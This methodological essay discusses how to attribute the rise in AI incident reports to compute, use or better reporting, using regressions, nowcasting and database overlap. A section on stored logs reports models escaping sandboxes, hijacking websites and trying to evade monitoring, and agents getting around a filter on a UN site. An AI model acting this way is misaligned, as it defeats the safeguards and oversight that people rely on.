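# Attributing the growth in AI incident reports to compute, deployment or reporting: spurious correlation and elasticity priors

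## What a rising count of AI incidents can mean

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Its yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022, then rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Over the same years, developers trained models with far more computing power (compute), many more people used AI, and journalists wrote much more about it. Any or all of these changes could have raised the count. Attributing the rise means estimating how much each one contributed.

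The yearly figures come from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 for 2025, up another 55%. Editors keep adding older incidents, so the totals for past years change. By July 2025, the total for 2024 had reached 265, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025).

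There is no comparable figure for 2026 yet, because the AI Index comes out in spring and covers the year before. The closest substitute is the running incident number in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, closed January 2026 at Incident 1361, and by the second half of September the database had reached Incident 1697. That makes 336 new entries in under eight months, but some of the events happened before 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes a batch for May to July that includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a sinus operation from 2023. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a narrower public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, has 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers warn that these are counts of published reports.

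### What the two main databases collect

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors check submissions against a threshold of AI involvement. Several news reports about one event count as one incident. The database deliberately covers a wide range of incidents. Its examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person.

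The other large source is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither, and merge duplicates. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as one that could plausibly have done so. Near misses therefore count as incidents in the AIID but mostly as hazards in AIM.

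Stanford HAI put AIM's average at 326 incidents a month over the half-year to January 2026, with a peak of 435 in January, more than the AIID has for the whole of 2025. At a yearly rate, AIM's count is about eleven times the AIID's. Both projects monitor the same AI systems and the same failures, so the whole gap comes from what each project counts as an incident and how hard it looks. A good part of any count of reported incidents therefore reflects how people looked for them.

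People close to the data agree that the rise in reported incidents has more than one cause. Reuel thought that the 2024 rise probably reflected both wider use of AI and greater public awareness. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Neither estimated how much each factor contributed.

### Use, risk and reporting

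Before an incident appears in a database, somebody has to use an AI system, the use has to go wrong or nearly wrong, and word of it has to reach the database. Let N be the amount of use, measured in users, messages or miles driven. Let λ (lambda) be the risk per use, meaning the expected number of incidents per unit of use, and let p be the reporting probability, the chance that an incident which happened enters the database. Then

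E[R] = N × λ × p

where R is the number of reported incidents in a period and E[R] is its expected value, the average that the same conditions would produce over many repetitions. The equation is an identity. It holds because of how λ and p are defined, so no data could refute it, and by itself it explains nothing. Its use is to show how many different histories lie behind one number.

The figures in this table are invented. In each of the three second years, R has doubled from 100 to 200.

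| | Use (N) | Incidents per million uses (λ) | Incidents that happened | Reporting probability (p) | Reported incidents (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: more use | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more risk per use | 50 million | 40 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: better reporting | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

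In the last row, nobody has suffered additional harm. R also goes from 100 to 200 if use doubles, risk per use halves and reporting doubles, although the actual number of incidents has not changed.

Products are awkward to divide into shares, so it helps to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log E[R] = log N + log λ + log p

In logarithms, the growth of R from one year to the next is the sum of the growth of N, λ and p. (Percentages compound rather than add.) Between 2023 and 2025 the AIID count grew by an average of 0.444 a year in natural logarithms, or about 56%. Growth of 30% in use and 20% in risk per use, with reporting unchanged, would account for this (0.262 + 0.182 + 0 = 0.444). So would a tripling of use, a halving of risk per use and a 4% improvement in reporting (1.099 − 0.693 + 0.039 = 0.445). Attributing the growth therefore requires information from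 outside the series. More years of the same count would not help, because each year adds one new number and three new unknowns.

Risk per use is also an average over very different uses, so it can change even when no single use has become riskier. Suppose there is one incident per million text conversations and fifty per million generated videos. If video grows from 1% to 2% of all use, average risk rises by a third. A shift like this may well have happened. MIT researchers, who use a language model to sort AIID entries, found that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Using the same kind of sorting, Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors had grown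 eightfold since 2022, and that those involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. A higher λ can therefore mean that AI systems work well enough to be useful for fraud, and not necessarily that they break down more often.

### From the identity to a regression

Nobody observes λ or p directly. What analysts have is covariates, measured series that might stand in for them. Training compute, C, may say something about λ, because compute goes with capability and capability changes what can go wrong. Media attention, M, may say something about p, because an event that no journalist covers rarely enters a database. The regression that relates the incident count to these series is

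log E[R] = α + β_C log C + β_N log N + β_M log M

α is a constant that absorbs the units of measurement, so N can be in users or in millions of users. Each β is an elasticity, the percentage change in incidents that goes with a 1% change in that covariate when the others are held fixed. If β_M is 0.5, then 1% more media attention goes with about 0.5% more reported incidents, and doubling attention multiplies the count by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

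The regression follows from the identity if risk per use is proportional to C^β_C and reporting probability is proportional to M^β_M. Substituting both into N × λ × p and taking logarithms gives the equation above, with β_N equal to exactly 1, so doubling use doubles reported incidents if risk per use and reporting probability stay the same. Analysts may still want to estimate β_N, because a count of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI and because risk per use may itself change as people gain experience. The elasticity β_C could be negative if larger models make fewer mistakes in each conversation, or positive if they produce more convincing fakes.

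Even very simple statistics can involve implicit choices about elasticities. On AIM's front page, the OECD observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Treating that share as a corrected incident rate assumes that β_M is 1, meaning that doubling the amount of AI news would by itself double the number of incidents found. If β_M is closer to 0.5, the share overcorrects and could fall even while incidents become more common.

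R is a whole number that varies by chance, so the regression needs a count model, which assigns a probability to each possible count given the expected one. The simplest is the Poisson model, which suits events that occur independently and has a variance equal to its mean. With 233 incidents expected, the standard deviation is the square root of 233, about 15, so a count of 362 would almost never occur by chance.

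AI incidents are not independent, though. A single fraud ring or one editor's research can generate many entries. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least fifteen of the 148 entries for May to July 2026 concern that country. The negative binomial model allows for such clustering with an additional parameter, k, which makes the variance μ + μ²/k for an expected count of μ. With an illustrative k of 20, the standard deviation around 233 is 54, compared with 15 under the Poisson model. A count of 362 is then unusual but no longer wildly improbable. An analyst who uses the Poisson model on clustered data will be far too confident in every elasticity estimate.

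The AI Index series, as published in Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), has only fourteen yearly values, from 2012 to 2025, most of them below 100, and the regression has four coefficients to estimate from them. Bayesian methods are appealing here because they let an analyst bring in knowledge from elsewhere. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about a quantity, here an elasticity, before using the data. The posterior is the distribution updated with the data. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under each possible value of the elasticity.

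Suppose the prior for β_N is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the data alone give an estimate of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If both distributions are normal, each is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the prior gets four times the weight of the data and the posterior is centred on 1.12. That result is sensible if the prior rests on good evidence about how use leads to incidents, but if the prior rests on a guess, the posterior mostly reflects that guess.

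### Why the cause matters

If increased use explains most of the rise, each conversation or robotaxi ride carries the same risk as before, but there are more of them. Total harm still grows, so public services have to grow too, including fraud investigation, help for victims, and courts' capacity to catch invented citations. The trend would not be a reason to tighten rules on how developers build models, though such rules might still be worthwhile on other grounds.

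A rise in risk per use means that the systems, or the purposes people use them for, have become more dangerous. The remedies then involve developers more directly, through testing before release, limits on particular functions and liability for damage. The right remedy still depends on the source of the rise. If swindlers using video tools account for it, a general reliability standard would not address the problem.

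If the count rises because reporting has improved, that is close to good news. The harm was already happening but went unreported, so a government that responded with emergency measures would be reacting to better reporting rather than to an increase in harm.

Published arguments often don't test whether a rise in incident counts comes from better reporting. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues for independent evaluation of AI systems partly by citing the rise from 149 to 233 to 362 as a sign that deployment is outrunning the capacity to assure safety. The paper has other grounds for its case, and this reading may be correct. But better reporting alone could have produced the same three numbers, and the paper offers no test that would distinguish the two explanations. Wrongly attributing the growth to compute could do just as much harm. If a regression attributes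 growth to compute when it came from use, legislators may limit the size of training runs while incidents keep rising with adoption.

Policy also affects the incident count. Booth noted that the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. Where these reports become public, they raise p, so a reporting law that works as intended will increase the number of recorded AI incidents.

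## Building the incident series and measuring changes in reporting

Analysts can remove some changes in reporting from the incident series by counting carefully, and they have to measure the rest. They have to do both before running any regression. If editors change how they collect incidents in the same year that compute or use jumps, the regression will attribute the resulting change in incidents to compute or use, and no later test on the same series can correct the error.

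### From database entries to a series

The series should count incidents, not the reports about them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the AIID held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Autonomous vehicles had about 7.5 reports per incident and deepfakes about 3.8, so counting reports would give a vehicle incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident. It would also count the effect of media attention twice, because attention affects both whether an incident enters the database and how many reports are written about it.

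Automated systems can split one incident into several. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after an accident can therefore add a second incident to the count.

Even a clean count of incidents hides large differences in their size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries concern individuals, but only six of the 2025 entries do. Three others describe safety tests and three are composites, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. Counting the conversations behind the entries gives 2 for 2024 and between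 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The rise is therefore threefold if we count individual cases, sixfold if we count entries, and at least five-thousandfold if we count harmful conversations. The last figure mostly reflects one company's decision to publish an estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues settle the unit in advance by writing a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, what event is counted, and over what period. An analyst who fixes these before looking at the counts cannot drift towards the version of the question that gives the most striking trend.

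Each incident then needs the date it happened, not the date someone reported it or an editor entered it. For example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an incident dated 10 November 2026 for Australia's decision to set up an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. The choice of date can even reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the expected monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID rose by 44% about every 37 months (95% confidence interval 11% to 87%) when they dated incidents by event, but fell when they dated them by report. Dating by event also removed most of the clustering, leaving a variance only 1.2 times the mean, close to the ratio of 1 that a Poisson model assumes.

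The definition of an incident has to stay the same throughout the series. AIM used older machine-learning methods to identify incidents until November 2024 and has used language models since then. The OECD has been reclassifying the earlier records to match. An analyst who joined an old download to a new one would see a jump or drop caused by the change in method. In November 2026, AIM listed as an incident a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted AI. A slightly stricter classifier would exclude all borderline cases of this kind, and there are enough of them to affect the series.

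The analyst should also keep a dated copy of the database, because the totals for past years keep changing. The 2024 total was originally 233 incidents and later rose to 265. Stanford HAI reported 55% growth for 2025 by comparing that year's 362 incidents with the original 233, which is reasonable because both counts date from soon after the end of their year. Comparing 362 with 265 gives growth of only 37%, but editors have had more time to add incidents to the 2024 total. If later additions raise the 2025 total by the same proportion as they raised the 2024 total, it will end up near 412.

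A frozen copy makes an analysis repeatable, but it also preserves any flaws in the collection. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 than in the years around it. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the database's own blog, attributes this to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. It does not give the size of the shortfall. If collectors found only 60% of the incidents they would normally have found, the growth factor from 2022 to 2023 would look 1.67 times as large as it should. The timing makes this worse because OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known candidate cause, in November 2022. A regression on the raw series would therefore compare an artificially low year before the release with an ordinary year after it. One remedy is to give 2022 its own coefficient, which lets that year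 depart from the pattern but uses up one of only fourteen yearly values.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent months always look too quiet, because some of their incidents have not surfaced yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data. If a share F of incidents normally reaches the database within the time that has passed, and n have arrived so far, the estimate of the final count is n / F. Its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance alone, is roughly √n / F. The figures here are invented:

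| Month of the event | Share normally recorded by now (F) | Recorded so far (n) | Corrected count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 92% | 45 | 49 | 7 |
| July | 80% | 38 | 48 | 8 |
| August | 60% | 28 | 47 | 9 |
| September | 20% | 9 | 45 | 15 |

The raw figures fell by four-fifths over the summer, while the corrected ones stayed almost flat. But the September estimate rests on nine incidents, so a regression should give it less weight than the others.

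Reporting delays differ widely between kinds of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. They corrected the latest month's count by multiplying it by up to five. For autonomous vehicles the mean delay was 170 days, but their fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. One correction for the whole database would therefore inflate recent deepfake counts or leave recent vehicle counts too low.

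The method also assumes that delays stay the same over time, but they have changed. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to surface, since people found them retrospectively. Applying those old delays to today's reports would create a surge that never happened. Recent delays cause the opposite error. They look shorter than they will turn out to be, because an incident from 2025 that nobody discovers until 2028 is not yet in the data. A correction that reaches back only a few months would have missed the 2021 wrongful arrest that Atherton's team added in 2026.

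### A check against mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles in California offer a rare test of how well press-based counts follow real events. Companies that test these vehicles on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year, and they face penalties if they fail to. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's vehicle incidents with the DMV's 793 collision reports. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month and the DMV between 0 and 22. (The paper gives the length of this period as 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

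The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Press coverage might have come later, so the researchers shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

They then sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, which run from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated. The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% that chance would produce. Cohen's κ (kappa) expresses agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

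κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in level found five in the DMV series and three in the AIID series, but only two coincided.

Some of this disagreement comes from small numbers rather than erratic reporting. The AIID had no vehicle incident in 54% of the months. The classification puts such months in a separate phase, which the DMV series never entered, so they could not match. Small counts also limit the correlation. Suppose that collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5.5, and that each has the same 6% chance of entering the AIID. Even with such steady reporting, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, because the AIID would receive less than one incident a month on average, and which months got one would depend largely on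 chance. The observed correlation is 0.123, well below that. Differences in coverage probably explain part of the remaining gap, since the AIID includes vehicle incidents from outside California and the DMV's reports include many minor bumps that no journalist would write about.

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the AIID's vehicle series rose slightly over the following six months because the suspension itself attracted coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a series that measured danger on the road should have fallen, and small numbers cannot explain why this one did not.

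Dividing incident counts by mileage gives a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, which would be about 1.1 per million miles over four years. But the p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.065 to +0.019 a month, which is consistent with a steep fall, no change or a moderate rise. The rate also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles from California alone, so expansion in other states would add incidents but not miles.

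Abraham and colleagues read the result as a sign that growth in deployment, not rising risk, drives the number of incidents. That is plausible but weakly supported, because the raw count was flat over the same period and the decline in the rate may be noise. They also argue that experts can recover from the AIID what the statistics miss, citing Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. However, they already knew the industry's history when they picked out these events, so the example illustrates their claim without testing it.

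For attribution, this lesson applies mainly to short-term movements. Yearly totals across all kinds of AI contain hundreds of incidents, so chance affects them much less than it affects a monthly series that is mostly zeros. Splitting the AIID's yearly series into months would give more data points, but it would mainly add noise and the effects of news cycles.

### Measuring the reporting probability

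Careful counting cannot correct for a change in the chance that an incident reaches the database. Analysts need a separate measure of that change, and the available measures have quite different faults.

Search interest is the easiest to obtain. Google Trends publishes an index of how often people search for a term, scaled so that the peak is 100, and Abraham and colleagues used the index for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention in a model of deepfake incidents. But incidents also cause searches. Fake images of Taylor Swift that circulated in January 2024, for example, set off a worldwide spike in attention. If serious incidents become more common and prompt more searches, a regression that holds search interest fixed will attribute part of a real increase to publicity. Searches for AI terms also rise as more people use AI, so the index partly measures use.

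Another measure is incidents as a share of all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that AIM's count of incidents was rising while the ratio of incidents to all AI-related events was stable. AIM's front page shows that ratio falling. Either way, incidents have grown no faster than AI news in general.

However, the share does not isolate changes in reporting, because AI news grows with product releases and use as well as with journalists' attention. Dividing by AI news therefore removes some of the growth in use too, and a flat share could mean that incident reports rose because of greater use or greater attention. The share also depends on news unrelated to harm. The OECD's software examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and finds around ten incidents or hazards among them. If coverage of data centres and share prices doubled the number of events to 2,000,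 the share would halve from 1% to 0.5% without any change in harm or in how thoroughly journalists report it.

The same caution applies to shares within the incident data. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some themes and declining for others. If a theme's share falls from 10% of 200 incidents to 8% of 400, its count still rises from 20 to 32.

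### Estimating missing incidents from overlap

Comparing two databases can help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see what fraction is marked.

Suppose that one database has 200 incidents for a year, another has 150, and 50 appear in both. The second database has found 50 of the 200 incidents in the first, or 25%. If it finds 25% of all incidents, its 150 must be a quarter of the total, so the total is 600. In general,

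estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 50 = 600

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two databases and m is the overlap. Together the databases contain 200 + 150 − 50 = 300 different incidents, so the estimate is that another 300 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This assumption fails when the databases draw on the same news. If 2,000 incidents happened and the press covered 600 of them, one database might include a third of the covered incidents (200) and the other a quarter (150). If the two selections are independent, a twelfth of the 600 (50) appear in both. The formula then returns 600, the number that the press covered, and misses the other 1,400. If both databases are also more likely to include the most prominent stories, the overlap grows and the estimate falls below 600. An overlap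 of 100 would give only 300.

The AIID's longest-running counterpart is AIAAIC, an archive of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that both take their material mainly from news and trade media. A source that does not depend on journalists, such as court records, insurance claims or hospital data, would make a much better second sample than AIAAIC.

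Other errors push the estimate upwards. AIAAIC accepts controversies, while the AIID requires harm or near harm. If 50 of the 150 incidents in the example lay outside the first database's scope, the estimate should be 200 × 100 / 50, or 400, rather than 600. Matching also takes a lot of work, because the two archives describe incidents in different data fields, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found. Missing ten of the 50 matches would raise the estimate from 600 to 750.

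Attribution depends more on the change in reporting than on its level, and overlap between databases is a more promising measure of the change. The share of one database's incidents that also appear in the other estimates the other's reporting probability. If that share rose from 25% to 40% over two years, reporting would have improved by 60%, and a bias that was the same in both years would cancel out. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values for this reason. But the bias may not be constant. If editors begin to check each other's archives for leads, or use similar software to scan the news, the overlap will grow even if the databases get no better at finding obscure incidents.

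AIAAIC and the AIID draw on much the same news but have grown at different rates, which suggests that collection effort varies. *AI for All* (2024) retrieved 575 incidents from AIAAIC in March 2023 and 551 from the AIID in July 2023. By May 2024, *Advancing Trustworthy AI* counted 905 in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID. These counts imply that AIAAIC grew by about 48% a year and the AIID by about 23%, although the two studies may not have counted AIAAIC's entries in the same way.

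### Incidents found in stored logs

Press attention matters less for a newer source of incidents, the records AI companies keep of what their systems did. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. These included escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. Unnamed sources gave the number and thought it could grow much larger.

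This figure is not comparable with the AIID's 362. The episodes come from both tests and real-world use, and they include failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so many would not count as incidents. The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At 400,000 runs, a misbehaviour rate of 5% would produce 20,000 episodes.

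A search of old logs raises the count of reported incidents without any new harm. Suppose that AI agents cause 1,000 minor incidents in each of two years. In the first year, five become public. In the second year, the company searches its logs and finds 900 incidents from each year, including the five already public. The count by disclosure date rises from 5 to 1,795, while the count by event date is 900 in both years. If the company had deleted the first year's logs, even the count by event date would rise from 5 to 900, and the error would not be visible in the correctly dated series.

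A case from the same month shows how an incident series depends on the unit and date used. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI agents accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June 2026 and got around a filter blocking them. The public learned of it in September. An incident database would probably record this as one incident in the spring. A tally of log entries could count more than 16,000, and a tally by disclosure date would place the activity in the autumn.

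Incidents from logs therefore belong in a separate series, with a note of which logs the company searched, how far back they go, what the search looked for and how many runs it covered. Adding them to a press-based series would also defeat the usual correction for media attention. A company's decision to search its logs, like a new reporting law, can multiply the number of known incidents in a month when press coverage of AI has not increased. A regression that measures reporting only by media attention would attribute that increase to something else, most likely compute or use, because both rise every year.

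## Measuring compute and deployment

Different measures of compute and deployment have grown at rates from threefold to tenfold a year, so the choice of measure affects how much of the rise in incidents each cause appears to explain.

Most of the growth rates in this table come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The compute figures are from its *Trends in AI* and chip data, the user figures from its *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), and the token figures from its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.) The message counts are OpenAI's, as reported by The Decoder. The spending figures are from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as used in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

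| Covariate | What it measures | Growth | Basis of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | Scale of the biggest models | 5× a year since 2020 | One estimate per model, often indirect |
| Installed compute | Capacity to train and run models | 3.3× a year since 2022 | Estimates from chip sales |
| Models above a compute threshold | Number of large models | Accelerating or flat, depending on the threshold | The same estimates as for training runs |
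| Users | Breadth | About 3× in the year to November 2025 (ChatGPT) | Irregular company announcements |
| Messages | Breadth and intensity combined | 5.8× in the year to June 2025 (ChatGPT) | A few company figures, none for 2023 |
| Tokens | Both, weighted towards heavy users | About 10× a year | Company statements and outside estimates |
| Business spending | Both, for paying firms only | 25× from 2023 to 2025 | One figure a year |
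| Countries or sectors | Breadth | Limited by how many there are | Occasional surveys |

### Compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Compounded over the two years from 2023 to 2025, that interval becomes 16-fold to 36-fold. The estimated rate also depends on which models are included, and for all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI estimates 4.4-fold growth a year.

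The compute series is least reliable after early 2025, because little information about the training of closed models has become public since then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest run it lists as known is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A series of the largest documented runs would therefore be almost flat after early 2025, while the fitted trend keeps rising fivefold a year. An analyst who uses the trend in a regression is largely extrapolating for 2025, the year in which the AIID count rose most.

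When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The bigger problem for attribution is that compute figures derived from test scores measure capability, so a regression that uses them cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of capability.

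Epoch AI estimates that installed compute, the combined computing power of all AI chips in place, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Installed compute is the more relevant measure because incidents come from systems that are running, but it is hard to know how many chips are running at any one time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

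Many of those chips have little to do with chatbots or agents. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the operating total, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Companies use some of the rest to select advertisements and social media posts. The amount of use each chip can support also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

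An analyst might prefer to measure the compute that one company uses. OpenAI has disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI has estimates for five developers, but only for the same three dates. Interpolating between these dates gives 25 monthly values, 22 of which add no information. Regression software would count all 25 as observations and greatly understate the uncertainty.

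The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises largely because training runs keep getting bigger, so it is a weak measure of how widespread large models are. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and 22 more that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that each year to 2028 will bring more new models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP than the year before. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, its median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Because the fixed-threshold count keeps rising, it could appear to explain almost any upward trend, whereas the steady count could not explain any.

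Some published counts are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Such forecasts are useful for planning regulation, but they should not fill gaps in a series used to explain what has already happened.

### Breadth and intensity of use

The number of users measures how widely an AI system is used, while the total number of messages also reflects how much each person uses it. At the end of July 2025, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. Total messages grew 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025. If the number of users tripled over that period, as it roughly did in the year to November, messages per user must have nearly doubled, which a regression on user numbers would miss.

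User numbers have other faults. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* points out that companies publish them irregularly and that each figure typically covers a single tool. Adding these figures together counts many people twice. A user may also be someone who asks one question a week, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts paying subscribers at only about 5% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. Measures differ even for one product. ChatGPT's web traffic grew only about 1.5-fold while its users tripled, probably because people moved to the app, which web traffic excludes.

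Tokens have grown faster than anything else in the table, but they measure the work computers do more than the number of chances for something to go wrong. Reasoning models generate many intermediate steps before answering, so one question can now use many times more tokens than it did in 2023. Google's total includes the AI summaries in its search results. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, about 700 million each. A few large employers could therefore substantially change a token series without much change in how the public uses AI.

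Business spending leaves out consumers, and it changes with price as well as use. If the price per token halves and spending stays the same, use has doubled. The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI, whose company database draws on company statements and press reports, warns readers not to treat any single data point as completely reliable.

The number of countries where people use AI soon reaches a ceiling, so the share of people using it in each country is more informative. In polls for Epoch AI, the share of US registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week barely rose, from 36.5% in the summer of 2025 to 38.9% in November. Over roughly the same year, daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold, to more than twice the number in the US. If editors find incidents in India less reliably than incidents in the US, the average reporting probability falls as India's share of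 use grows, and the recorded count grows more slowly than use even if risk per use stays the same.

Counts of firms or sectors that have officially adopted AI miss much of its use at work, because many workers use it informally. Among Americans who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their employer provided a chatbot.

The best measure of use depends on the kind of incident. Invented citations in court filings probably rise with the number of lawyers who use chatbots, while accidental database deletions by coding agents probably rise with the number of tasks people give them. The AIID covers both kinds and many others, so no single measure of use suits the whole count. Running a separate regression for each kind would allow a more suitable measure, but each series would contain even fewer incidents.

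### From compute to incidents

Compute is one of the causes of deployment, so the two are not simply rival explanations. More training compute has consistently made models more capable, and more efficient chips lower the cost of each answer. People use systems more when they are more capable and cheaper, and more use leads to more incidents. Capability may also change the risk of each use. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it may also produce more convincing fakes, and people may trust it with more important work.

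The link between compute and use may be weak for many people. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of recent users had used AI to look up information, which does not obviously require the most capable model. ChatGPT's many non-paying users mostly had models well behind the best. Free access and growing habit may have affected their use more than the size of the latest training run.

Some of the causation also runs from use to compute, because revenue from users pays for chips. Heavy use in one year can therefore raise compute in the next. Epoch AI cites rapid revenue growth as a reason OpenAI and Anthropic can secure a larger share of the world's compute. Installed compute is also used to run models as well as train them, so part of it is a measure of use. The compute used in the largest training runs is a better candidate for a cause that comes before use, but it can affect the incident count only after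 a developer releases the model and people adopt it.

A little algebra shows how this causal order affects a regression. Suppose that use depends on compute as follows:

log N = a + γ log C

where a is a constant and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of use with respect to compute. Putting this into the regression for reported incidents, with media attention held fixed, gives

total elasticity of incidents with respect to compute = β_C + β_N × γ

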